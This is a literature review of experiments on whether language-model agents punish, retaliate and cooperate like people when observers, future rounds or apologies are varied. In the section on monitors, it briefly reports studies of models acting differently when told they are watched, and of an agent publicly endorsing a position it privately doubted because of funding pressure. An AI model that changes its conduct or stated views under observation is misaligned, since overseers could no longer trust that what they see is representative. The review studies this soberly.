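In a well-known experiment by Jordan, Hoffman, Bloom and Rand (2016), subjects could pay to punish a player who had refused to share. A new player, the chooser, was told whether a subject had punished and then decided how much money to send that subject in a trust game. The experimenter tripled this amount, and the subject decided how much to return. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025) reproduces the results. Choosers sent 62 per cent of their money to subjects who had punished and 45 per cent to those who had not. The punishers deserved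 the extra trust, since they returned 45 per cent of what they received, compared with 37 per cent for the others.

The same person can belong to more than one audience. A future partner may also be tempted to cheat, and an experimenter may decide whom to invite back. An experiment can show which gain a punisher is responding to only if it specifies what the observers will be able to do.

### The closest test with a language model

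Cross and colleagues ran this game with agents based on GPT-4o and also varied whether the chooser would learn of the punishment. Their experiment is the closest existing test of whether observers change a language model's decision to pay to punish.

A helper has $10 and can share it with a recipient, but a program controls the helper and always gives nothing. An agent watches as an onlooker and can punish the helper by paying $2 to take $6 from it. Another agent, the chooser, then decides how much money to send to the onlooker. The amount triples, and the onlooker returns as much as it likes. Before deciding whether to punish, the onlooker knows whether the chooser will learn of its decision, which happens in the public condition but not in the private one.

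Before each decision, each GPT-4o agent had to respond to several other prompts, and its responses became part of the prompt for the decision. In one response, it described the situation. Another prompt gave it a persona with an occupation, a background, personality traits and a "cooperation tendency", and it had to explain how it approached fairness compared with maximising its own payoff. It also had to say what kind of person it was dealing with and how that person might respond.

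Cross and colleagues added the last two prompts because simpler agents did not behave like people. Without personas, every agent punished. With personas but without the question about the other person, choosers sent almost the same share of their money to punishers (48.5 per cent) as to others (48.0 per cent). With both prompts, choosers sent more to punishers than to others (50 per cent compared with 41 per cent), and punishers returned more than others did (55 per cent compared with 45 per cent).

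These last agents punished in 64.8 per cent of public trials and 48.9 per cent of private ones. Cross and colleagues give the sample size as 400. This probably means about 400 trials in each condition, because 200 in each would give a χ² of only about 10, and they report 18.68. With either sample size, the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

They attribute the drop of 16 percentage points to reputation, and the punishment that remained in private to an intrinsic wish to enforce fairness. They present both explanations as predictions about people. The agents did respond to information about who would know, but the results don't support this division of motives.

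The share who punished in private, 48.9 per cent, depends heavily on the personas that Cross and colleagues wrote. One is an altruistic charity director who believes in karma, and another is a ruthless executive who cares only about personal gain. A study with more personas like the executive would probably have found less punishment in private, without any change in GPT-4o. The figure therefore reflects the choice of personas more than how strongly GPT-4o, or anyone else, is inclined to enforce fairness.

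Without the personas, GPT-4o's punishment rate was already at its ceiling, and it was close to the ceiling in Li and Shirado's third-party game. An audience affected punishment only after Cross and colleagues gave the agents personas that supplied reasons to differ from one another. Nobody knows whether an audience would affect GPT-4o without a persona if punishing cost more.

Even private punishment may have reputational causes. Jordan and Rand have proposed that people may punish in private out of a habit they acquired where others usually find out. Dislike of inequality could also explain some private punishment, as in Crockett and colleagues' hidden condition.

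The 16-point drop is also hard to interpret. The prompt specified whether each onlooker's decision would be public or private. Human writing contains many stories of people who behave better in public, and a model could follow that pattern without considering what the chooser would do. It would have helped to include a condition in which the decision was public but nobody who learned of it would ever deal with the onlooker. We also cannot tell whether publicity raised punishment or privacy lowered it, because there was no third condition that did not mention visibility.

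Asking agents how the other person might respond could also have contributed, since the question encourages them to think about the impression they make. Cross and colleagues compared public and private punishment only in agents that had answered this question, so the drop might be smaller in a model that reads the rules and decides without answering it.

Punishing in public was also unprofitable. If the chooser had $10, like the helper, a punisher received about $0.90 more than a non-punisher, which tripled to $2.70. An onlooker would have to keep about three quarters of this to recover the $2 it paid to punish, but punishers kept less than half of what they received. The agents could not know these figures in advance and may have expected a larger reward, but an accurate calculation of profit would not have led them to punish more in public.

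Subtracting one rate from the other also assumes that each punishment has a single motive. An agent that wanted both to look trustworthy and to enforce fairness might punish in either condition, and the calculation would treat its motive as purely intrinsic. The drop reflects only agents that punished because they had an audience, and it may be smaller than their actual share because the audience discouraged others from punishing.

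Even if reputation caused the whole drop, the drop would not be evidence of deterrence. The chooser, as the onlooker's future partner in the trust game, could treat the onlooker as the helper had treated the recipient, by sending nothing. But the onlooker could not punish in that game, so its earlier punishment gave the chooser a reason to trust it and no reason to fear it. An onlooker that punished purely to deter would have had no reason to punish in either condition.

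The direction of the effect matches the human results. In Kurzban and colleagues' second experiment, the share of people who punished rose by 23 percentage points when an experimenter would know their decision and by 25 when the other students would too. GPT-4o's rise was smaller, but different personas could have produced a different number, so the gap doesn't measure how much less the model responds to observers. The students' audience also had no further part in the experiment, whereas GPT-4o's onlookers had something to gain from the chooser. The GPT-4o result comes from a single model that OpenAI has since replaced, and another model might not respond to an audience at all.

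### Future partners and cooperation

Other experiments have varied what observers know but measured cooperation rather than punishment. In a second study, Cross and colleagues had GPT-4o agents play six rounds of a public goods game, with new partners each round. In one condition, a player could send an anonymous note about a group member to that member's next partners. Over the six rounds, agents contributed an average of 27.4 out of 60 points without these notes and 35.5 with them.

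When Cross and colleagues also prompted the agents to think about how to maximise their own earnings, contributions were 12.5 points without the notes and 30.4 with them, a difference of about 18 points instead of 8. An agent that contributes to protect its reputation should behave this way, because focusing on earnings weakens other reasons for contributing but not this one. But the prompt also included a question about how the current condition should affect the agent's cooperation, which may have drawn the agent's attention to the notes.

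*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested smaller open-weight models in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In the public condition, models were told that future opponents would see their choice, and that cooperating would add a point to their reputation score while defecting would remove one. In the private condition, the choice was anonymous. Making the choice public raised cooperation by an average of 11.6 percentage points in three reasoning models and 3.9 points in two models trained mainly to follow instructions. The instruction-following models were less consistent and sometimes cooperated more in private.

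These results may not carry over to punishment. Under Jung and colleagues' scoring rule, a player loses a point for defecting even if the opponent has a record of defecting, so protecting its score would lead a model to retaliate less in public. Whether an audience encourages punishment depends on whether it admires punishers, and a prompt that awards points for cooperation fixes the answer in advance. In Jordan and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, choosers could decide for themselves what to infer about a person who punished.

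### Possible offenders as an audience

In one published game, agents who see a punishment can later commit the same offence. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) added a manager to a public goods game with five players and 20 rounds. The players elected a manager every five rounds. The manager saw each player's contribution and could spend up to 10 tokens per round on punishment. Each token came out of the manager's earnings and took 3 from the target.

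Seyedin and colleagues varied what the others learned. When punishment was transparent, all players saw who had lost tokens, how many, and the manager's justification. When it was hidden, only the target found out. When it was anonymous, the target saw the loss but was not told who had caused it or why.

These conditions suit a test of deterrence. A transparent punishment can deter both the target and everyone else, whereas a hidden one can deter only the target. An anonymous punishment may not deter even the target, who cannot be sure that the loss was a punishment. A manager that cared only about deterrence should therefore be most willing to pay for transparent punishments and least willing to pay for anonymous ones. A researcher would have to compare managers that faced similarly low contributions, because players who see others punished may contribute more, leaving less to punish. Elections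 also complicate the test because a manager might punish publicly to win votes.

Seyedin and colleagues report how visibility affected broken promises about contributions, but not its effect on how much the managers spent on punishment. Their results therefore leave open whether transparency changed the punisher's choice. Broken promises rose from 0 per cent of the relevant messages under transparent punishment to 2.0 per cent under anonymous punishment for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2.4 per cent for GPT-4o and 4.3 per cent for Grok 3. Qwen Plus broke its promises about as often in both conditions (21.4 and 21.7 per cent).

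Even this is weak evidence, because Seyedin and colleagues ran only a few trials of each condition and give no estimate of how much the results varied. They warn against relying on differences of a few percentage points. They also give figures for six models, but their appendix lists hidden and anonymous trials for only four. Targets in the anonymous condition could also have guessed that the manager was responsible, since only the manager could punish.

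### Monitors

Experimenters and monitors don't interact with a model later in the game, so its response to them cannot come from deterrence or a wish to attract partners. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (Covas and Hidalgo Toledo, 2026) studied this kind of audience in debates rather than punishment games. In 100 debates, four GPT-5.2 agents discussed whether AI is conscious. Depending on the condition, the prompt told them that university researchers, unnamed observers or an automated AI system were evaluating them, that nobody was monitoring them, or that researchers were their audience but were not monitoring them.

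The study mainly measured how vocabulary changed over a debate, using the number of different words divided by the total number of words. This ratio rose by 24.9 per cent when researchers were evaluating the agents, by 20.6 per cent when nobody was monitoring them, and by 17.7 per cent when researchers were only an audience. The only two conditions that differed significantly from each other were evaluation and audience. The study therefore did not establish a difference in vocabulary between monitored and unmonitored agents, although its title suggests one.

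Agents with an audience also wrote messages that were about 3 per cent longer. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo read the debates and found the same philosophical positions in every condition, but monitored agents tended to present them in numbered lists, while unmonitored ones wrote in more continuous prose. A model in a punishment game might likewise explain its decision more formally when observed and still make the same decision, so researchers should measure what it spends on punishment as well as what it writes.

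A model told that it is being observed may also infer that it is being tested, since, as Covas and Hidalgo Toledo point out, safety evaluations often involve this kind of monitoring.

Observers with power over an agent may change its decisions as well as its wording. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) compares agents' public positions with their off-the-record answers. In one example, a Claude Opus 4.6 agent publicly supported a climate statement that it still had doubts about. It explained privately that its coalition could lose funding if it refused, because the chair helped to allocate the money. The agent cited the observer's power over funding, not just being observed. This is a single example, and the explanation may not be the real cause of the agent's choice.

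### The number of observers

Searches turned up no study that varies how many observers learn that a language model has punished someone, although a model that punishes to deter should respond to how many of those observers might offend.

The human evidence is limited too. In Kurzban and colleagues' second experiment, students spent an average of $0.63 more on punishment when a whole room would know than when only an experimenter would, but the difference was not significant. Their figures are compatible with anything from about $1.00 less to $2.30 more, so the experiment could have missed a substantial effect. It also changed the kind of observer along with the number, and neither the experimenter nor the other students could later wrong the punisher in the game.

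The closest study of language models, *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025), is about helping in an emergency. It placed simulated agents with zero, one or four other bystanders and found that the number affected whether they helped. It explains this by diffusion of responsibility, in which people are less likely to help when others could do so instead. Similarly, if a prompt adds onlookers who could also punish, a model may leave the punishment to them. It would then punish less, even though the extra observers increase the deterrent value of punishing. A test of audience size therefore has to state that the observers can see the punishment but cannot punish anyone themselves.

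## Whether expected future rounds change punishment and retaliation

### How repetition affects people

People punish even when they don't expect to meet the offender again. In Fehr and Gächter's public goods experiment, the chance to punish raised contributions even among participants who joined a new group each round. Participants in fixed groups knew which round was the last, yet most of them contributed everything in that round. They seem to have expected others to punish free riders even when the punishers had nothing left to gain.

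In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (Fehr and Gächter, 2002), no two participants met twice. About 84 per cent of the participants still punished somebody at least once in six rounds, and they punished low contributors in the last round much as they had before. A wish to prevent future harm to themselves cannot explain this punishment.

These experiments don't show how much repetition adds to punishment. Fixed groups contribute more than groups of strangers, so they have less to punish. Comparing total punishment would therefore understate the effect of expecting to meet again. A fair comparison would measure how much people in each kind of group punish equally low contributions.

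Krasnow and colleagues provide better evidence that people punish with future dealings in mind. Their participants did not single out partners known for cheating other people, and they avoided spending money to reform defectors who were a risk only to others. They also cooperated more with the defectors they had punished than with those they had not. People would behave this way if they punished partners to get better treatment from them later. A language model that resembled people would therefore still punish when there were no further rounds, but would punish more readily when it had to deal with the offender again.

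### Why the prisoner's dilemma gives an ambiguous answer

Most studies that vary how many future rounds a language model expects use the prisoner's dilemma, where the only way to retaliate is to defect. This is a serious problem because expecting fewer rounds has opposite effects on defection and costly punishment.

A deterrer has less reason to pay for punishment when he expects fewer future rounds, and in the earlier example he stops punishing once the continuation probability falls below about 0.57. Defection, by contrast, usually makes money in the current round. A selfish player refrains from defecting because he could lose the partner's cooperation later, and that risk matters less when the game may end soon.

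Suppose two players earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. One player defects in the first round and then copies whatever his partner did in the previous round. His partner cooperated in the first round, so he will cooperate in the second. If she forgives him and cooperates, she earns 3 in the second round. If she retaliates by defecting, she earns 5, but he will defect in the third round, and she will have to cooperate in that round to restore cooperation, earning 0 instead of 3. Retaliating gains her 2 points now and loses her 3 if there is another round, so forgiving earns her more only if the probability of another round is above two thirds.

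A purely selfish player becomes less forgiving as fewer rounds remain, and an experimenter could mistake this for a growing desire to punish. A player who retaliated only to teach the other a lesson would become more forgiving, because there would be fewer rounds in which to benefit from the lesson. Most players probably have both motives, so their behaviour could change in either direction.

### Tournaments with longer and shorter matches

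Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) used these payoffs in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*. They entered language models in tournaments against ten simple programs, such as one that copies its partner's last move and one that never forgives a defection. Each tournament had 24 players and five phases. Types that scored well in one phase became more numerous in the next, and unsuccessful types died out.

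Each match had a 10, 25 or 75 per cent chance of ending after each round, depending on the tournament. The prompt stated this chance, listed the match's earlier moves and told the model to maximise its total score. All three settings used Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, which newer models have since replaced.

The next table shows how often each model cooperated after a round in which it had cooperated. The last column measures retaliation as the model's cooperation rate after its partner cooperated minus its rate after its partner defected. The number of further rounds is calculated without the limit of 30 rounds per match.

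| Model | Chance of ending after each round | Expected further rounds | Cooperated after partner cooperated (%) | Cooperated after partner defected (%) | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 9 | 99.2 | 3.4 | 95.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25% | 3 | 98.1 | 1.7 | 96.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 0.33 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 9 | 99.2 | 15.5 | 83.7 |
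| GPT-4o mini | 25% | 3 | 99.5 | 18.5 | 81.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 75% | 0.33 | 100.0 | 16.7 | 83.3 |

Gemini's retaliation hardly changed when the chance of the game ending rose from 10 to 25 per cent. Retaliation here is the difference between how often Gemini cooperated with partners who had cooperated and with partners who had defected. Gemini became 1.7 percentage points less forgiving of defection, but it also became slightly less cooperative with partners who had cooperated. The small drop in forgiveness is consistent with self-interest but not with deterrence, since a player has less reason to deter future defection when it expects fewer rounds.

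At a 75 per cent chance of ending, Gemini's retaliation disappeared because it almost always defected, whatever its partner had done. It cooperated in only 2.2 per cent of its moves, compared with 85.2 per cent at a 10 per cent chance of ending and 76.8 per cent at 25 per cent. A partner can exploit only a player who cooperates, so the zero in the fifth column must also rest on very few cases. Gemini clearly responded to the shorter expected future, but it did so by abandoning cooperation rather than by becoming less willing to punish.

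GPT-4o mini's forgiveness rate rose from 15.5 to 18.5 per cent between the first two settings, as deterrence predicts. Its rate of cooperation after exploiting its partner also rose, from 33.3 to 55.9 per cent, although it had nothing to forgive in those cases. This suggests a general shift towards cooperation rather than a weaker tendency to retaliate. When the game had a 75 per cent chance of ending, the model cooperated in 95.7 per cent of its moves, where a selfish player would have defected. Partners exploited it six times in that tournament, and it retaliated five times and forgave once, a forgiveness rate of 16.7 per cent.

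Small differences between these tournaments may also be due to chance or to the opponents. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament once, and the mix of players changed more in some than in others. When each round had a 10 per cent chance of being the last, the programs that moved at random or alternated died out, while a program that tried to infer its opponent's strategy grew from two copies to seven. When the chance was 25 per cent, the mix never changed. The two figures for each model therefore describe its responses to different mixes of opponents, and whether it makes sense to forgive depends on who has defected.

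Another tournament kept the 10 per cent chance of ending but put a random player back in at each phase. Gemini's forgiveness rose from 3.4 to 11.0 per cent and GPT-4o mini's from 15.5 to 23.4 per cent. Raising the chance of ending from 10 to 25 per cent had changed both rates by less. When the only opponents were other language models, the inference program and random players, GPT-4o mini forgave 47.3 per cent of the time.

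The models also had to explain each move, and Payne and Alloui-Cros had two language models classify about 3,200 of the explanations. When the match had a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round, nearly all of Gemini's explanations mentioned how long it might last. When the chance was 25 per cent, Gemini cooperated in 62.5 per cent of the moves where it mentioned this and 81.6 per cent of those where it did not. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that thinking about the future affected Gemini's choices. Gemini may also have decided to defect first and then mentioned the chance of ending to justify it.

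If the models' explanations are a guide at all, they suggest self-interest. In one match against a program that usually copies its partner's last move, Gemini noted the 25 per cent chance of ending and wrote that it should "prioritize maximizing my points in the short term". It also expected its opponent to defect again, and did not mention teaching it anything. GPT-4o mini sometimes mentioned a 75 per cent chance of ending and then cooperated to build trust in case the match continued, so a model can evidently mention the chance of ending without giving it much weight.

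### Whether models respond to the probability itself

A model that weighs future payoffs should respond to how likely the game is to continue, not just to being told that it may. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, tested this by repeating a prisoner's dilemma experiment that Dal Bó had run with students. In some games, players knew that there would be one, two or four rounds. In others, called dice games, the game continued after each round with a probability of 0, 0.5 or 0.75, which gives the same lengths on average.

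Each player received 65 if both cooperated and 35 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 100 and the cooperator 10. A player who defects on a cooperative partner therefore gains 35 in that round, but loses 30 in every later round if the partner never cooperates again. A selfish player can have a reason to cooperate only if the probability of another round is at least 35/65, or about 0.54. Such a player has none at 0 or 0.5 but may have one at 0.75.

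The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices.

| Player | One round, fixed | Dice, 0 | Dice, 0.5 | Dice, 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10.3 | 9.2 | 27.4 | 37.6 |
| GPT-4o | 21.9 | 31.2 | 48.4 | 36.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.5 | 3.1 | 22.7 | 13.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.0 | 3.1 | 9.0 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
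| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 25.0 | 62.5 | 65.2 | 65.9 |
| Average of the six models | 16.2 | 33.3 | 38.4 | 37.8 |

People cooperated more each time the probability of another round rose. When it rose from 0.5 to 0.75, where a selfish player has in theory the most reason to change, their cooperation increased by 10 percentage points. Over the same range, five of the six models cooperated less, and the sixth, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, increased its cooperation by less than a percentage point. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models respond to whether there may be future rounds but not to how likely those rounds are.

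The models varied widely around this average, however. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 cooperated more when a second round was possible. Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost always cooperated in the dice games, so its cooperation could hardly increase. DeepSeek-R1 almost never cooperated, and it is hard to say whether it ignored the probability of another round or expected its opponents to defect.

The first two columns are a useful comparison because a game with one round and a game with no chance of continuing have identical incentives. People treated the two games alike. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated in 37.5 per cent of choices in the one-round game and in all of them in the other, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate also more than doubled. The other four models averaged about 9 per cent in both games. The two Claude models therefore seem to have responded to the mention of continuing, even though the prompt gave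 the chance of it as zero.

The samples are small. Judging by the design and the percentages, each model made 32 choices in each one-round condition, so the 3.1 per cent for o1 is a single choice. The jump for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is too large to be chance, but many of the other differences could be. The models also played against one another, so their cooperation in later rounds partly reflects their partners' behaviour.

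In any study of punishment that varies the expected number of future rounds, differences in prompt wording could also affect the results. If a model punishes less in a "single round" than in a game with a continuation probability of 0.8, the reason may be the shorter future or the different wording. Comparing two continuation probabilities in otherwise identical prompts better isolates the effect of future rounds.

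### Fixed endings and announced last rounds

Teo tested the Qwen 2.5 models with two versions of the public goods game. One lasted ten rounds, and the other had an 80 per cent chance of continuing after each round. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, contributed between 1.8 and 3.3 more tokens out of 20 in the open-ended version, depending on how much randomness Teo allowed in its answers. The smaller models contributed about the same in both.

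The open-ended game lasts five rounds on average instead of ten, so a tendency to cooperate more in longer games would not explain the higher contributions in it. They are in line with game theory, though, because selfish players' incentives depend on whether there is a known last round. If everyone contributes fully, a player who free rides gains 12 tokens once, but loses 12 tokens in each later round if the others then stop contributing. Players in the open-ended game can always expect four more rounds on average, so contributing can earn them more tokens than free riding. When everyone knows which round is last, reasoning backwards from it removes this incentive.

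Teo then added a sentence to the ten-round game announcing that the current round was the last. The 32-billion-parameter model still contributed its usual amount at every level of randomness except one, which Teo treats as noise. The Qwen models also did not reduce their contributions as the end approached. Their contributions rose slightly on average at every model size, whereas contributions in the human data Teo uses for comparison fell by 0.91 tokens per round.

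Teo concludes that the model identifies the type of game and produces the level of cooperation that goes with it. In this account, which is one of category retrieval, the model has learned that people cooperate more in open-ended games but doesn't calculate the incentives in the current round. Together, the results fit this account well, since a model that calculated why open-ended games favour cooperation should also account for the fact that nothing can follow a last round.

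There are other explanations for contributing in the last round. A player who contributes out of fairness has no reason to stop then, even if he fully understands that it is the last round. The 32-billion-parameter model also contributed more when Teo told it that the others would contribute more, at about the same rate as people who cooperate conditionally. If it was matching the others and they were still contributing, it would have kept contributing too.

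The announcement may not have been convincing either. The prompt that Teo reproduces describes a ten-round task, lists only two rounds of history, and then labels the current round as the final one. If the tests used this history, the model received contradictory information about how many rounds were left.

Teo also used only one continuation probability. Comparing 0.8 with 0.2 in the same wording would test more directly whether the model calculates the value of future rounds. All of these results concern contributions by one family of models. The punishment prompts in Teo's appendix don't include the number of rounds remaining, so we can't tell from them whether Qwen would punish less near the end.

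Some newer models defect in the last round. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), 25 models played 38 games, including ten-round prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games. The prompts included the current round number and the total number of rounds, so the models did not have to count.

| Model | Cooperation in round 1 (%) | Cooperation in round 10 (%) |
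|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 99 to 100 | 56.3 and 56.9 |
| GPT-5 Nano | below 2.7 | below 2.7 |

Gemini 3 Pro still cooperated more than 54 per cent of the time in round 9. Gemini 3.1 Pro's cooperation also dropped to zero in round 10, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated 58.9 per cent of the time. People typically cooperate in 10 to 20 per cent of last rounds, according to research Affonso cites.

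Language models can respond to their position in a game, as the two Gemini models did, though Teo's models did not. Teo suggests that the ability appears only in models larger than 32 billion parameters. Size cannot fully explain the difference, because the Claude models are also frontier models and mostly kept cooperating. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but adds that it may just be less inclined to reason backwards from the end of the game.

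A model that defects in the last round may be applying a textbook rule, that selfish players defect when no further round can follow, rather than calculating. Full backward reasoning would lead to defection in every round, and Gemini 3 Pro defected in far fewer. But its behaviour could also be a sensible response to its opponents, because cooperating for nine rounds and then defecting gives the highest payoff against a partner who returns cooperation.

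Affonso's figures for the newest models have limited precision because each model played each fixed strategy only once per game. The averages also combine results against friendly and hostile opponents. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 92.8 per cent of rounds after its partner had cooperated and in 4.5 per cent after its partner had defected. Its 57 per cent cooperation rate in the last round may therefore reflect almost full cooperation with some opponents and almost none with others.

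The same averages cannot show whether retaliation fades towards the end. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in only 2.8 per cent of rounds that followed a partner's defection, which looks like consistent retaliation. But it defected on everyone in the last round, so its defections there are not evidence of retaliation.

Affonso describes the newest Google models as defecting when punishment becomes impossible. If that is right, they behaved like players who had been cooperating to avoid retaliation. But players who respond to the threat of punishment may not be willing to accept a loss themselves to punish and deter others.

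### Reputation among strangers

A longer future can also matter when nobody meets the same partner twice, if agents can learn how others have behaved. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a donation game. In each round, one agent could give up some of its own payoff to give another a larger benefit. Partners never met again, so the recipient could not return the favour or take revenge. But in some versions, the recipient could send the whole group a message about what the donor had done, and later donors could refuse to help agents with a bad reputation.

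Zhu and colleagues show that selfish agents should never donate in a game of known length or in an endless game without gossip. In an endless game with gossip, donating can benefit a selfish agent if the discount factor is at least the points the donor gives up divided by the points the recipient gains. The discount factor is how much a point in the next round is worth compared with a point now, and it plays the same role in this kind of calculation as the probability of another round.

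The four models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models came close to donating only when the game was endless and included gossip. In the endless game, they never donated without gossip and donated between 69 and 100 per cent of the time with it. In games of known length, they mostly refused even with gossip. GPT-4o mini, which answers directly, donated 36 per cent of the time in the endless game without gossip, although it had nothing to gain.

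The study also compared discount factors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99. Cooperation generally rose with the discount factor, especially in the reasoning models. This is better evidence of calculation than Zheng and colleagues found, because the models responded to how much the future was worth, not just whether there was one. But these agents had more help, since their prompts told them to pursue their own long-term interest and they reflected on how to do so before acting.

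It is less clear that reasoning made the difference. DeepSeek-V3.1 allows the most direct comparison because it can answer with or without writing out its reasoning. In the endless game, it never donated in either mode when there was no gossip. When there was gossip, it donated 100 per cent of the time with reasoning and 94 per cent without reasoning.

Zhu and colleagues also found that when a donor refused to help, the reasoning models mostly sent messages criticising him, whereas the other models mostly sent neutral comments. The researchers interpret the criticism as an attempt to deter. It may be one, but the models gave up nothing to send it, so it cannot show that a model would give up anything to discourage an offender. Refusing to help somebody with a bad reputation is even weaker evidence, because the donor keeps what he would have given up to help.

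### Costly punishment remains untested

No published study appears to have varied the number of expected future rounds and measured how much a language model then pays to punish. Existing experiments on costly punishment each held the prospect of future interaction constant. Li and Shirado described future interaction as uncertain, and Liu and colleagues ruled it out by using new players in every trial. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' 15-round game, the agents could not recognise an earlier offender. Comparing punishment across these studies would not isolate the effect of expecting future rounds, because the offences, the price of punishing and most of the models also differ.

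Liu and colleagues' models punished players they would never meet again, so deterrence cannot fully explain the punishment. The models might still punish more if they were going to meet the offender again.

One of Affonso's 38 games lets an onlooker pay to reduce the earnings of a player who has divided money unfairly. Like most of the games, it appears to have lasted ten rounds, with the total stated in the prompt. The analysis of last rounds covers only the cooperation games, but the data are public, so a first test could be to check whether models pay less to punish in round 10 than in round 9. An unchanged rate would be evidence against the idea that models punish to deter unfairness. A drop would be harder to interpret, since a model might have learned that selfish players keep their money at the end.

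Results on cooperation don't show whether expected future rounds affect punishment, even for a model whose cooperation depends closely on them. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth. In a last round, it might refuse to pay for punishment because it could no longer get anything in return, or it might pay as much as before because it punishes unfairness whatever follows. Claude Opus 4.6 was willing to cooperate when nothing could follow, but that doesn't show whether it would also pay to punish.

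## Whether an offender's apology reduces retaliation

### How people respond to apologies

People often punish an offender less if he apologises, but this depends on the offence. Fischbacher and Utikal (2010), in *On the Acceptance of Apologies*, tested this with a prisoner's dilemma in which players cooperated by answering a fairly easy quiz question. A correct answer took 40 points from the player and gave his partner 120. After the first player answered correctly, the second could profit by getting his own question wrong on purpose. Some players didn't know the answer, so the victim couldn't be sure that a wrong answer was deliberate. The offender could then send a message in his own words, and the victim could pay 0.2 points for each point he took from the offender.

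Another version had no quiz. Players chose whether to give up the points, so every offence was deliberate. The table shows how many victims punished the offender.

| Version | Punished a silent offender (%) | Punished an offender who apologised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz, free messages | 65 | 48 |
| Quiz, messages cost 5 points | 79 | 58 |
| Quiz, no messages possible | 52 | – |
| No quiz, free messages | 57 | 71 |

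When the offence might have been an accident, victims punished apologisers less often than offenders who stayed silent, but about as often as offenders who had no way of sending a message. Fischbacher and Utikal conclude that staying silent increases punishment, not that apologising reduces it. In a study of language models that only compares "apologised" with "did not apologise", a penalty for silence could therefore look like leniency after an apology. Such a study also needs a condition that does not mention apologies.

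An apology affected whether victims punished but not how much. Victims who punished an apologiser took about as many points as those who punished a silent offender.

After deliberate offences, victims punished apologisers more often and took more points from them (45 on average, compared with 30 from silent offenders). Fischbacher and Utikal (2013), in the journal version of *On the acceptance of apologies*, also report that such apologies backfire. Few offenders apologised for clearly deliberate offences, which weakens this evidence. The percentages in the working paper imply only seven such apologies, and victims punished five of the seven apologisers. The difference in how often victims punished is not significant when this version is analysed alone. However, Fischbacher and Utikal cite a supporting ultimatum game experiment by Skarlicki, Folger and Gee, in which responders rejected unfair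 offers more often after an apology than after no message.

Deterrence cannot explain any of this leniency, because players never met the same partner twice. Victims seem to have used the apology to judge whether the offence was an accident, which affects what the offender deserves. They had some reason to trust it, since Utikal (2013) found that people were less likely to write fake apologies than honest ones, and that receivers forgave honest ones more often. But offenders also apologised to avoid punishment, doing so after 41 per cent of offences when the victim could punish and only 9 per cent when the victim could not.

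### Why a costly apology might be credible

Ohtsubo and Watanabe (2009), in *Do Sincere Apologies Need to Be Costly?*, give a theory of when an apology should convince a victim. An offender who values the relationship can prove it by paying a price that an exploiter would refuse to pay. Let B be what the offender gained from the offence, G what he gains from each later round of cooperation, and w the probability of another round. A price a separates the two kinds of offender if

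B < a < G·w/(1−w)

An exploiter won't give up more points to apologise than he gained from the offence, so a convincing apology has to take more than B points. A sincere offender will give up that many as long as the restored relationship is worth more to him. The relationship is worth the value of each round of cooperation multiplied by w/(1−w), the expected number of further rounds, which is N in the earlier formula for deterrent value. If the offence gained 5 points and each round of cooperation is worth 3, an apology that takes between 5 and 12 points works when w is 0.8. When w is 0.2, the relationship is worth only 0.75 points, so no amount works. When few further rounds are expected, a deterrer therefore has less reason to punish, and it is also harder for the offender to prove that he is sincere.

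Ohtsubo and Watanabe tested whether the price of an apology affects how people respond to it in an experiment with 42 students. Each student believed that a partner had kept 800 yen out of 1,000, and then received the message "I am sorry but I had no choice." Half learned that the partner had paid 500 yen to send it, and half that it was free. Seven of the 21 students who received the free apology sent a complaint, compared with one of the 21 who received the costly one. The 500 yen supposedly went to the experimenters, so the students were not responding to compensation.

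But a complaint took no money from either side, so it was not costly punishment. Everyone also received an apology, so the experiment could not compare an apology with none. A costly apology does not necessarily reduce punishment either. In Fischbacher and Utikal's experiment, charging for messages did not make apologies more effective. Ohtsubo and Higuchi used written scenarios and found that an apology's cost was more strongly associated with perceived sincerity than with forgiveness.

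### What victims want the offender to understand

An offender can also acknowledge the wrong after being punished. Gollwitzer, Meder and Schmitt (2011), in *What gives victims satisfaction when they seek revenge?*, compared the theory that victims are satisfied when they see the offender suffer, whatever the cause, with the theory that revenge satisfies only if the offender understands it as a response to what he did. Their three experiments gave much more support to the second theory.

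*What makes revenge sweet?* (Jarrett, 2011) describes a study in which participants solved anagrams with a fictitious partner, who then claimed most of the raffle tickets they had earned together. Participants could take revenge by reducing his share. Those who did were more satisfied than those who did not, but only if they received a message suggesting that he had understood the punishment.

This fits both deterrence and retribution. A punishment can teach an offender a lesson only if he connects it with the offence, and a victim who wants him to accept blame needs this too. Either motive could also make a victim more lenient towards an offender who already understands what he did wrong. But the experiments measured satisfaction, not how much victims would pay to punish.

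### Kinds of acknowledgment

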